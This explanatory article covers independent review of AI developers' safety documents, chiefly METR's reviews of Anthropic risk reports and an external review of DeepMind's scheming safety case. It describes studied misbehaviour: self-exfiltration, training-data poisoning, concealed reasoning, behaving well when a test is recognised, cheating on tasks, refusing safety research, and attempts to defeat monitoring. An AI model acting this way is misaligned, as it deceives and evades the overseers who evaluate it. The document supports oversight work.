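# Independence and Honesty of Outside Drafters and Auditors of AI Safety Documents

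## What safety documents do AI companies publish, and what do outsiders do with them?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, publish documents in which they describe what those models might do wrong and argue that the danger is small enough to accept. Each company usually writes the documents about its own models. Some outsiders write parts of the text, some check it, and some collect their own evidence and publish separate assessments. It is an open question how much their work makes the documents more complete or more candid.

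AI companies themselves have supplied the public with most of the details about the technology and its risks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and President Donald Trump's administration has encouraged them to police themselves on safety. In September 2026, executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord. They pledged, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

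### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

When a developer, the company that builds a model, releases a new one, it publishes a system card reporting the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. NPR found that companies can give few details about how they reached their results. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a September 2026 model, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up AI research and development by a factor of at least 1.5, according to thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

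In a risk report, the developer states how much danger it thinks its models pose, often for several models at once. Anthropic wrote an early one in 2025 about sabotage, by which it meant harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company concluded that this risk was very low, though not negligible, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) summarizes the argument. Anthropic listed nine pathways to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself out of the company's control, and named mitigating factors for each. It also made three claims that bear on all nine: Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of independent work; it could not reliably hide its reasoning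 on complex tasks; and it was unlikely to hold dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next. A reader who accepts these claims can discount every pathway at once, so an error in any of them would weaken the argument about all nine.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its author starts from a top-level claim and sets out the evidence for it, the assumptions behind it and the conditions under which it holds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a sample claim in its report on third-party assessments: "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development".

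In a safety case, a developer argues that risk falls below some threshold, whereas in a risk report it only estimates the risk. Anthropic called its 2025 pilot document a "risk report" because it was not claiming to have reached any level of risk it had set in advance. It described the exercise as practice for the stronger argument that its own policy would one day require. The report was still structured much like a safety case, with claims, supporting claims and evidence for each.

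The first people to read these documents are those who decide whether to go ahead with training or release. The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage process. Staff first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to substantially help someone build a biological weapon. If it has, they add safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. The developer can respond to a bad result without cancelling the launch, by training the model to refuse certain requests from the general public, disclosing the problem, or postponing the launch.

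Rival companies read the documents too. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, often talks to researchers at AI companies who study other companies' system cards and risk reports to learn how those companies handle practical problems such as monitoring. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra adds that the documents seldom contain enough detail to help these researchers much. Scientists and officials outside the industry depend on the same documents and are less able to fill the gaps from their own experience.

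### Drafters, reviewers and assessors

An outside drafter writes all or part of a safety document. An outside reviewer checks a document that the developer wrote. An independent assessor gathers evidence and builds its own case about risk, without starting from the developer's case.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has done both of the last two jobs. It is an American non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have given it free access to models.

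When METR published its review of the 2025 sabotage report, it distinguished a review from what it called a holistic assessment. In a review, the developer presents its own evidence and arguments and the outsider criticises them, whereas in a holistic assessment the outsider builds the case for risk or safety from the beginning. For the review, Anthropic sent METR drafts of the report with and without the passages it meant to withhold from the public, shared internal material, and answered questions. METR went through the claims one by one, and agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning.

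For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to a wide range of non-public information. The report examines whether AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) used inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission, and keep going once someone tried to stop them. It sorts the facts into means, motive and opportunity. It also covers several companies together, in line with METR's (2025) goal of judging whether the frontier AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk, which no single company's report could settle.

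On 5 November 2026 METR published one work of each kind about Anthropic. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) started from what Anthropic had written in August. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was METR's own attempt to establish how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

A reviewer starts with the questions the developer chose to address, although a good reviewer may notice a dangerous risk the developer left out. Cotra thinks this makes it premature for outsiders to focus mainly on reviewing. In her view, companies' statements about loss of control are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and outsiders would do more good by forming hypotheses about risk and producing evidence on them. METR's 2025 review partly supports her. METR's staff found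 claims definite enough to rate one at a time, but one of their complaints was that Anthropic had not said which tasks counted as "complex" in its claim about hidden reasoning, which makes that claim hard to refute.

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outsiders' work by function. In "confirmation," a reviewer repeats a developer's tests, examines its methods, or traces its reasoning from results to conclusion. In "robustness," outsiders apply their own methods. This is part of an independent assessor's work, but the term also covers someone who attacks a single safeguard and offers no view on the whole. In "supplementation," the developer brings in specialists to design tests for its internal use. A biosecurity expert who designs such a test and also writes up the result for the system card is also an outside drafter.

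Besides METR, six bodies appear often in this work:

- Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend.
- SecureBio, a non-profit, evaluates what models can do in biology. In October 2026 it was reviewing a chapter of an Anthropic risk report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.
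- Transluce is a non-profit research group whose head of governance also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an association in the evaluation industry.
- Redwood Research, another non-profit, studies the danger that humans lose control of AI systems.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests advanced models, in some cases before release.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on standards for the outside evaluation of AI developers.

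### Independence, completeness and candour

An outsider is independent if the developer does not influence its pay, appointment, methods, conclusions or publication. Companies sometimes use the word more narrowly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator could meet that test and still be chosen by the developer. Reuters reported that experts have raised this concern because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out their reviews.

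A document is complete if it includes the facts that bear on its conclusion. It is candid if its author states unfavourable facts and doubts as plainly as favourable facts. Every sentence in a document can be true without the document being complete or candid.

Suppose a company tests whether its model will explain how to make a banned poison. Its system card accurately reports that staff asked for instructions 500 times, that the model refused every time, and that two university chemists checked the wording of the questions. The company leaves out a second test, in which the same staff spread the request over twenty messages and got usable instructions in 60 of 100 attempts. Readers will wrongly conclude that the model refuses such requests, and a line-by-line fact-check would find no errors. To discover the omission, someone has to ask what other tests the company ran, and the company has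 to answer.

Suppose the company adds a fourth sentence saying that results varied more in longer conversations. This makes the document slightly more complete but hardly more candid, because a candid author would print the 60 out of 100 next to the 500 refusals.

In its 2025 review, METR called the evidence in Anthropic's report reasonably complete because there were few places where a little more information or investigation could have significantly changed its opinion of the conclusions. This is a workable test of completeness, and the invented system card fails it because one more sentence would overturn the reader's view.

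Outsiders' own documents can fall short in the same ways. METR disclosed in the Frontier Risk Report that it had sometimes held back an unflattering claim about a company when the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main findings. A fully independent assessor with little information may be completely candid and still miss what matters most.

### Why a developer's own account may lean favourable

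A developer's safety document can be too optimistic even if nobody lies, and pressure to meet a release date is one reason. The deadlines outsiders face give some indication of that pressure. NPR reported that SecureBio disclosed having four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release, while a voluntary standard for evaluators says at least 20 are often necessary. A company in that much of a hurry has little time to deal with a surprising result in the last week or to run the extra experiment that would explain it.

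Competition also discourages candor, because a developer that dwells on its model's dangers may lose customers to a rival that does not. Companies have a legal reason to be guarded too, since a frank admission in a published report can be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Cotra points out that outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but would profit far less than company employees from faster development.

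Authors may also simply believe in their work. The Frontier Model Forum lists errors that reviewers commonly find in safety arguments: treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, selecting only supportive data, arguing in a circle, and underestimating attackers' abilities. Someone who has spent a year building a model can make any of these mistakes sincerely.

These are reasons to expect bias, but they do not show that any particular document is biased. Anthropic had an internal team write a critical review of the 2025 sabotage report and published it alongside METR's review. However, in its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic called the catastrophic risk from automated research very low. METR (2026) reviewed part of that report and judged that it did not adequately support this conclusion.

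An outsider who suspects that a safety document is slanted will struggle to prove it, because the developer holds most of the facts. The developer knows how it trained the model, how much computing power it used, what its unreleased models can do, and what has gone wrong inside the company. During the 2025 review, METR had to ask Anthropic how it checked the accuracy of its monitoring systems, how its training might have affected the model's visible reasoning, and whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. METR also received estimates of the growth in computing power between models that it could not directly verify. Some of this material will never be published. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, which is why it shows the material to outside evaluators, who can then publish reasoned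 conclusions.

### The developers' view of outside assessment

Developers generally welcome outside assessment as an addition to their own safety work. The Frontier Model Forum holds that third-party assessments can complement internal safety processes and corporate governance but do not replace them. It argues that internal teams understand their own systems far better than outsiders can, and that few organisations can do the assessments to a high standard. Assessors also lack common technical standards, so their results are hard to compare. Repeating a developer's tests in full takes a great deal of time and computing power, and may be impossible where the methods are secret.

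Most of this is hard to dispute, since a team with four days cannot replace one with months. But the Forum represents the companies being assessed, and in its account the developer makes the important choices, including when to bring in an outsider and how deeply the outsider may investigate. It also recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". That advice protects trade secrets, but it also preserves the gap in knowledge that the Forum cites as a reason outsiders cannot replace internal teams. Anthropic, itself a developer, has since stated a more ambitious aim of closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. To that end, it began giving a team from METR access much like an employee's in October 2026.

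## How does an outside reviewer test a safety argument?

An outsider who sees little of a developer's internal material can still test the reasoning in its safety case. Engineers in older industries began in the 1970s to ask for a written argument explaining how a system's design and tests together made it safe. In the 1990s they began to lay the argument out as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed a stricter version of this method, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a safety case that Google DeepMind had published.

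### From the top claim to the evidence

The reviewer starts by restating the top claim precisely enough that it could turn out to be false. "Our model is safe" is too vague to check, so the reviewer might replace it with "Version 3 of the model, used by our own engineers with the tools listed below, will not cause a billion dollars of damage before our next review in six months." Restating the claim often shows straight away that the developer has tested something narrower than it asserts.

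The reviewer then breaks the claim into sub-claims. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, which means that if all the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. Safety cases often use sub-claims that only make the conclusion likely. Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe because it cannot help with any of four dangerous tasks. The conclusion follows only if no other task is dangerous. The reviewer adds this missing assumption to the tree as a "side claim" and asks what evidence supports it.

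At the bottom of the tree, each sub-claim rests on evidence such as a test result or a log. The reviewer asks how much more likely this evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A result that would probably have turned up either way is weak evidence, however much work went into it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a tool that decides whether software has passed its tests. The engineers trust the tool because it did well on the previous version of the software. But if the requirements have changed since then, Bloomfield and Rushby give that record no weight, because it doesn't show how well the tool handles the new requirements.

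### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason why a claim could be false or its evidence irrelevant. For example, an engineer might say that a bridge can carry 20 tonnes because a lorry rated at 20 tonnes drove across it. A photograph of the bridge collapsing under 15 tonnes would be a rebutting defeater, since it contradicts the claim. Evidence that the lorry was empty would be an undercutting defeater. The bridge might still be able to carry 20 tonnes, but the crossing would no longer be a reason to think so.

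The reviewer goes through the tree looking for defeaters and notes beside each one whether anybody has answered it. The developer can answer a defeater by showing that the worry was mistaken, or by changing the system or the argument so that the worry no longer applies. Some doubts always remain, and Bloomfield and Rushby tolerate them as long as someone has examined each one and made a conscious decision about it. In their view, a case fails when it may contain doubts that people have missed or ignored.

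Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, calls a safety case "indefeasible" if its writers have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information could change their assessment. No reviewer can be certain that a case meets this standard, so in practice the reviewer judges how thoroughly the writers searched for defeaters, or reasons the case might be wrong. This search is often not very systematic. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, note that engineers have no standard way of looking for defeaters, and they sort real examples into seven categories that could serve as a common starting point.

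### A worked example: 40 failures in 40 trials

Suppose a developer writes that "the model cannot do task X, because it failed 40 of 40 trials". The reviewer first questions the word "cannot", since no finite number of failures shows that success is impossible. The trials can only put an upper limit on the success rate.

If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of 40 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^40, which equals 5% when *p* is about 7.2%. If the true success rate were higher than that, a run of 40 failures would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 7.2% the upper 95% confidence bound. The "rule of three" approximates this bound by dividing three by the number of trials, which here gives 3/40, or 7.5%.

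So the 40 failures are compatible with a model that succeeds about one time in fourteen. Someone who asked such a model ten times would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. Lowering the upper bound on the success rate to 1% takes about 300 trials with no successes, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Barrett and colleagues say that safety engineers typically want a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take three billion trials.

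All of this arithmetic assumes that the trials resemble the situation the developer is worried about. Perhaps the testers wrote poor prompts, and a better prompt would have got the model to do X. Additional trials with the same poor prompts would not reveal this. One of the formulas that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure, makes the point clearly. Write P(e | c) for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) for its probability if the claim is false. The weight of the evidence is then:

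(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The weight is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for weak evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim. If the model cannot do X, it is certain to fail all 40 trials, so P(e | c) is 1. If the prompts were good and a capable model would succeed one time in five, a capable model would fail all 40 trials in about one of every 7,500 runs of the experiment, and the weight is almost exactly 1. But if the reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the prompts were so bad that even a capable model would always fail, P(e | not c) rises to about 0.5 and the weight drops to about 0.33. The weight would still be about 0.33 after 4,000 failures with the same prompts.

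These probabilities are invented, and reviewers rarely have good ones. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against numbers and prefer rough judgements such as low, medium and high. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that they also do not say how much weight is enough for a reviewer to accept a claim.

The reviewer of the 40 trials might end up with a record like this one:

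| Defeater | Would more of the same trials help? | What would answer it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true success rate could be as high as 7% | Yes | About 300 failures, for a ceiling of 1% | Open |
| The prompts were weak | No | A skilled team tries hard to make the model succeed | Open |
| The test tasks do not represent X | No | Experts in X compare the tests with real cases | Open |
| The model failed on purpose | No | Separate evidence that the model was trying | Open |
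| The tested model lacked tools that users will have | No | New trials with those tools | Answered: the developer ran them |
| The developer tested an earlier version | No | New trials on the release version | Answered: the developer ran them |

With four defeaters unresolved, the reviewer would not accept the claim that the model "cannot" do X. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the model succeeds less than about 7% of the time on these tasks with these prompts. The developer could accept that wording, do the missing work, or argue for safety another way, such as by showing that its safeguards would prevent harm even if the model could do X.

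*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a table of this kind for a case that builds on DeepMind's. Its authors based most of the argument on the controls around the model instead of on what the model cannot do, which made many defeaters that would have been fatal to DeepMind's case less serious. They left some defeaters open and warned readers not to take an open entry as evidence that the case will fail.

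### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In its 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, because that would require both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. DeepMind reported tests suggesting that the model lacked at least one of these abilities, which is enough to support the conclusion if severe harm really does require both.

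Barrett and colleagues had a team of six who each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had very little contact with DeepMind. The company clarified what it meant by its top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. In between, the team worked from published documents.

Each member of the team first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody would just adopt a colleague's opinion. The team then examined the scope of the case, built its own model of the system, and listed ways the system could cause harm. To check the logic, two members took one branch of the argument each, looked for defeaters at every claim, and then criticised each other's work. Other members weighed the test results and read the literature DeepMind had cited.

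Many of the reviewers' concerns were about what DeepMind was claiming. The top claim in its diagram was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text dealt only with harm from scheming. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves, as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The case covered "internal deployment", which might have meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also could not establish whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on a release or had meant it as exploratory research.

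They also challenged the premise that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, on which much of the argument depended. DeepMind had labelled its support for this as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees. They looked for counterexamples and found two good ones, neither of which required anyone at the company to be stealthy. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

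The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike examples count against the premise as DeepMind worded it, but less against what DeepMind probably meant, because both were accidents and DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate sabotage. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold. The CrowdStrike losses were well above it, since the reviewers cite an estimate of about $2 billion for the United Kingdom alone.

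DeepMind had used 11 tests of situational awareness, but nine were variations on one pattern, so Barrett and colleagues counted only about three distinct tests. As with the 40 trials, repeating a test gives little evidence about abilities it does not measure. The reviewers concluded that the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

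Finally, DeepMind had left known doubts unresolved. It had listed several defeaters itself and called them important, but said that the case would still hold in the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. DeepMind had already noted roughly half of the twenty or so defeaters on the reviewers' list. For those, the reviewers' contribution was to object that DeepMind had mentioned the problems without solving them.

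This exercise shows that outsiders with almost no access can find serious gaps in a published argument. But the team judged the document as if DeepMind had used it to justify a release, which it may not have done, and one would not expect a research paper to include some of the missing items, such as a hazard log. Bloomfield, who co-invented Assurance 2.0, also co-wrote the preprint, so the favourable verdict there on the method is not independent. The reviewers praised DeepMind for being unusually explicit about its argument and said that the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

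### What the reviewers recommend

Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to form their own views on how the system could cause harm, how serious the harm would be, and which parts of the argument are weakest before reading the developer's views and comparing the two. Reviewers who read the developer's views first are likely to think about the risks the developer thought about and miss the others.

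They also recommend writing "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. The team wrote three, arguing that DeepMind relied too heavily on behavioural tests, assumed too much about human oversight, and offered evidence about the model but none about the company's own processes. A counter-case gives the developer a connected argument to answer, which is more useful than a list of complaints. It does not have to show that the model will cause harm. The team was less enthusiastic about formally weighing evidence. The two members who tried it found that it sharpened their thinking, but the outputs were "not directly useful".

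Much of the advice is for developers. A developer should say which decision the safety case supports, which version of the model it covers, what evidence would overturn the conclusion, and when the case expires. The case needs an expiry date because companies keep trying to make their models more capable, and situational awareness is useful in a commercial product. The developer should also name the organisation as the author, rather than individual employees, because people find it easier to give and take criticism when it is not aimed at a colleague.

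Above all, the team wanted a conversation. They noticed many of the main problems on their first reading, and with closer contact they could have sent the case back at once and asked for the missing material. Instead, they spent weeks reconstructing it. But a proper exchange would take several rounds, and their single round took four person-months, so it would be hard to fit into a release schedule as tight as the one SecureBio faced.

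### Confirmation bias and the hostile reviewer

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a more basic objection to safety cases. "There is always a way to argue that something is safe", Leveson wrote in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of slides. People who set out to prove that a system is safe will concentrate on evidence that it is and read ambiguous evidence as support, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias.

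Leveson's main example is the Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017) recounted in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe. In a talk on risk management in the oil and gas industry, published by the MIT Energy Initiative, Leveson said that the accident report had named the use of safety cases as a major contributor and described a "culture of paper safety".

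Leveson would stop certifying systems on the basis of a safety case, which is an argument that the system is safe. In a 2014 mailing-list post headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson argued that regulators should require a specific process instead, because a company that has to follow one can't select what the regulator sees. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a dissenting post on the list, describes companies that had presented the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of rule, and reports no systematic bias in the safety-case version. That is one person's experience, as is much of the evidence on the other side. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases but consider confirmation bias a credible one.

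People who defend safety cases usually accept that authors are biased and rely on someone else to correct for it. Peter Wilkinson, who helped regulate British offshore oil platforms in the 1990s, made this argument in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He agreed with Leveson about confirmation bias and said it was why British and Australian regulators put so much emphasis on rigorously challenging safety cases. He thought the Nimrod case was a badly flawed example from which little could be learned about systems with a competent regulator.

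Barrett and colleagues took the same idea further. They began their review intending to show that the system was *not* safe to deploy, and they call this a powerful way to counter the authors' bias. They credit the approach to Leveson, although in the slides she made the much more drastic proposal to drop safety arguments as a basis for certification.

The idea is plausible, since a reviewer looking for faults will search where the author had no reason to look, but there is little evidence for it. Wilkinson conceded that there had been few rigorous studies of whether safety cases work, partly because major accidents are rare and it is hard to show that a document prevented one. He relied on a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that British safety-case rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. But Vectra was reviewing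 perceived benefits, and it credited most of the improvement to companies having to examine their own operations systematically. That supports writing safety cases, but it is little evidence about the effect of hostile reviewers. British offshore regulators also had legal powers that Barrett's team did not.

The timing of a review also limits what it can do. Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent outside reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias, but observe that these reviewers usually arrive late and only from time to time. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to search for defeaters while writing. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, engineers who check safety only after building a system have a strong incentive to look for small patches that they can argue are "safe enough".

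A reviewer told to refute a case may also develop the opposite bias and treat every fault as serious. Barrett's team reported both missing elements in a diagram and an unsupported central premise, but only the unsupported premise gives a reader much reason to doubt the conclusion. METR judges completeness by whether a little more information could significantly change the reviewer's opinion. That test would help a reviewer separate serious faults from minor ones.

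The obvious experiment would be to plant known errors in a safety case and give it to two teams, one told to refute it and the other told only to check it. Barrett and colleagues had only the team told to refute it, and they planted no errors. They therefore cannot say how many problems the team missed, or whether six careful people without the hostile instructions would have found the problems it did find.

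## What have outside reviews found, and what did companies change?

METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments about the risks of its 2025 and early 2026 models, and was one of several outsiders who reviewed an OpenAI testing method. It found faults every time, and both companies made changes. But Anthropic never changed its conclusion that the risk was very low, and METR agreed with that conclusion all three times. In the last of the three, published in May 2026, METR agreed even though it thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

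### A wrong answer about training

Anthropic sent METR a draft of its 2025 sabotage report on 20 August 2025, and METR finished its review on 28 October. Besides the drafts, METR received sample data from earlier tests of Opus 4's behaviour and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to decide that the model was below one of the company's danger thresholds. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research about what Apollo had seen when it tested an early version of the model.

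METR wrote a checklist of assumptions it wanted to rely on and asked Anthropic to confirm them. Several were about the model's written reasoning. Models like Opus 4 write out their thinking before they answer, and a developer can read it for signs of bad intentions. But if the developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning while still acting on them. Anthropic first told METR that it had put a negligible amount of this pressure on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published more about the problem in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

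METR caught this mistake just by asking a follow-up question, but no reader of the published report could have caught it. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so that it could compare their answers with the company's. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

The corrected fact strengthened METR's main objection. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but thought that a model might conceal a bad motive by something like instinct, without any written reasoning, especially after training that discouraged it from writing such thoughts. A model might also recognise a test without writing that down, and behave well during it, so METR trusted Anthropic's behavioural tests less than Anthropic did. METR also complained that Anthropic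 had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning training data.

METR classed these three objections as "significant", meaning they created real uncertainty about a claim but did not affect the main conclusion. It reserved "critical" for problems severe enough to make it disagree with the conclusion, and found none. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published review listed 3 and 9. Anthropic dealt with some issues in conversation or in private messages, and some issues on the final list were new, so the drop of 11 is not a count of Anthropic's edits.

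At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in computing power behind Opus 4 and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. It did not give readers the figures. METR's disagreements slightly reduced its confidence in Anthropic's conclusion, but METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to be very dangerous.

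### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic published a sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, and METR began its official review the next day. Journalists were therefore writing about a document that METR had not yet reviewed, though Anthropic had already been candid in places. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) led with Anthropic's admission that, in some tests, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly given small amounts of help with chemical weapons.

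Anthropic gave METR the full text of its sabotage risk report, including five passages withheld from the public, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR sent its draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. METR then published a review of each version, so readers can compare the two reviews. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the original, and the second review covers the revision.

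METR had two main objections. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios to test whether the model would misbehave, but a model that recognises a scenario as artificial may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often this happened or how much it affected the results. METR also knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. While measuring how long a task the models could handle, it had recorded 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in quite the same way.

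The other objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not think would reliably catch a worrying new ability.

METR listed 8 significant and 15 minor issues with the original report, and 6 significant and 9 minor issues with the revision. An appendix lists the issues METR dropped, including the two significant ones that the revision resolved. In the first, Anthropic had based an argument on the idea that dangerous goals would mostly come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward, and METR had replied that they could also arise at other stages of training. In the second, METR had asked Anthropic to specify what abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. Several of the dropped minor issues concerned claims that Anthropic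 had not explained, such as that poisoned data would be unlikely to have much effect alongside large amounts of ordinary data.

After the revision, METR fully accepted Anthropic's claim that its normal training was relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous goals. This was one of Anthropic's four main claims, and METR had previously only "mostly" accepted it. METR kept both of its main objections and remained "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

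Anthropic also did not fix at least one omission that looks easy to correct. In 2025, it said its conclusion depended partly on no other major AI developer using Claude on a large scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The Opus 4.6 report left out this condition. METR called the omission a significant issue both before and after the revision.

Anthropic answered some objections only in private. It explained to METR why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models, and METR withdrew its objection, but Anthropic did not include the explanation in its report. In another case, Anthropic told METR that an experiment on the model's ability to misbehave without attracting attention had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR published this in its review, adding that it was now slightly less worried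 about the model's skill and slightly more worried about errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR also suggested that Anthropic monitor nearly 100% of the activity in Claude Code, its programming agent, instead of 10%, and that it have people try to defeat the monitoring. METR published the results of one such exercise on 26 March, two weeks after the reviews, so it had probably started that work before it published the advice.

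### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic used the same survey in its February 2026 risk report, this time as the main support for its claim that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations with participants, an internal review, and some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up its research.

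The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would all have chosen it, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", meaning a chance below 1%.

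Eleven of the 16 chose the lowest option at first. Three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind, or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It wrote in the risk report that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

METR had already criticised a similar sentence in the sabotage report. It could do this without special access because Anthropic had published the original answers in the system card. METR worried that people might feel pressure to change their answers if the company contacted only those who had given alarming ones. During the later review, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. The system card had not disclosed this. Anthropic thought this person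 "was clearly answering something different", but it had counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer directly.

METR found further problems with the survey. Employees could see from its title and opening sentence that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Both might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. METR's experiments on how AI affects software developers' productivity had also made it doubt that people can judge such effects accurately in a survey.

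Anthropic had considered only full automation, so better survey answers would not have been enough to fix its argument. If AI wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans only chose what to study, AI progress could still become much faster and bring the same dangers. Anthropic had also assumed, without argument, that AI would automate AI research before automating research in other dangerous fields.

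METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because people had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result and to say that the question was about "modest" improvements. It published an updated review on that assumption, with four significant and three minor issues still open.

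### OpenAI's request for advice on gpt-oss

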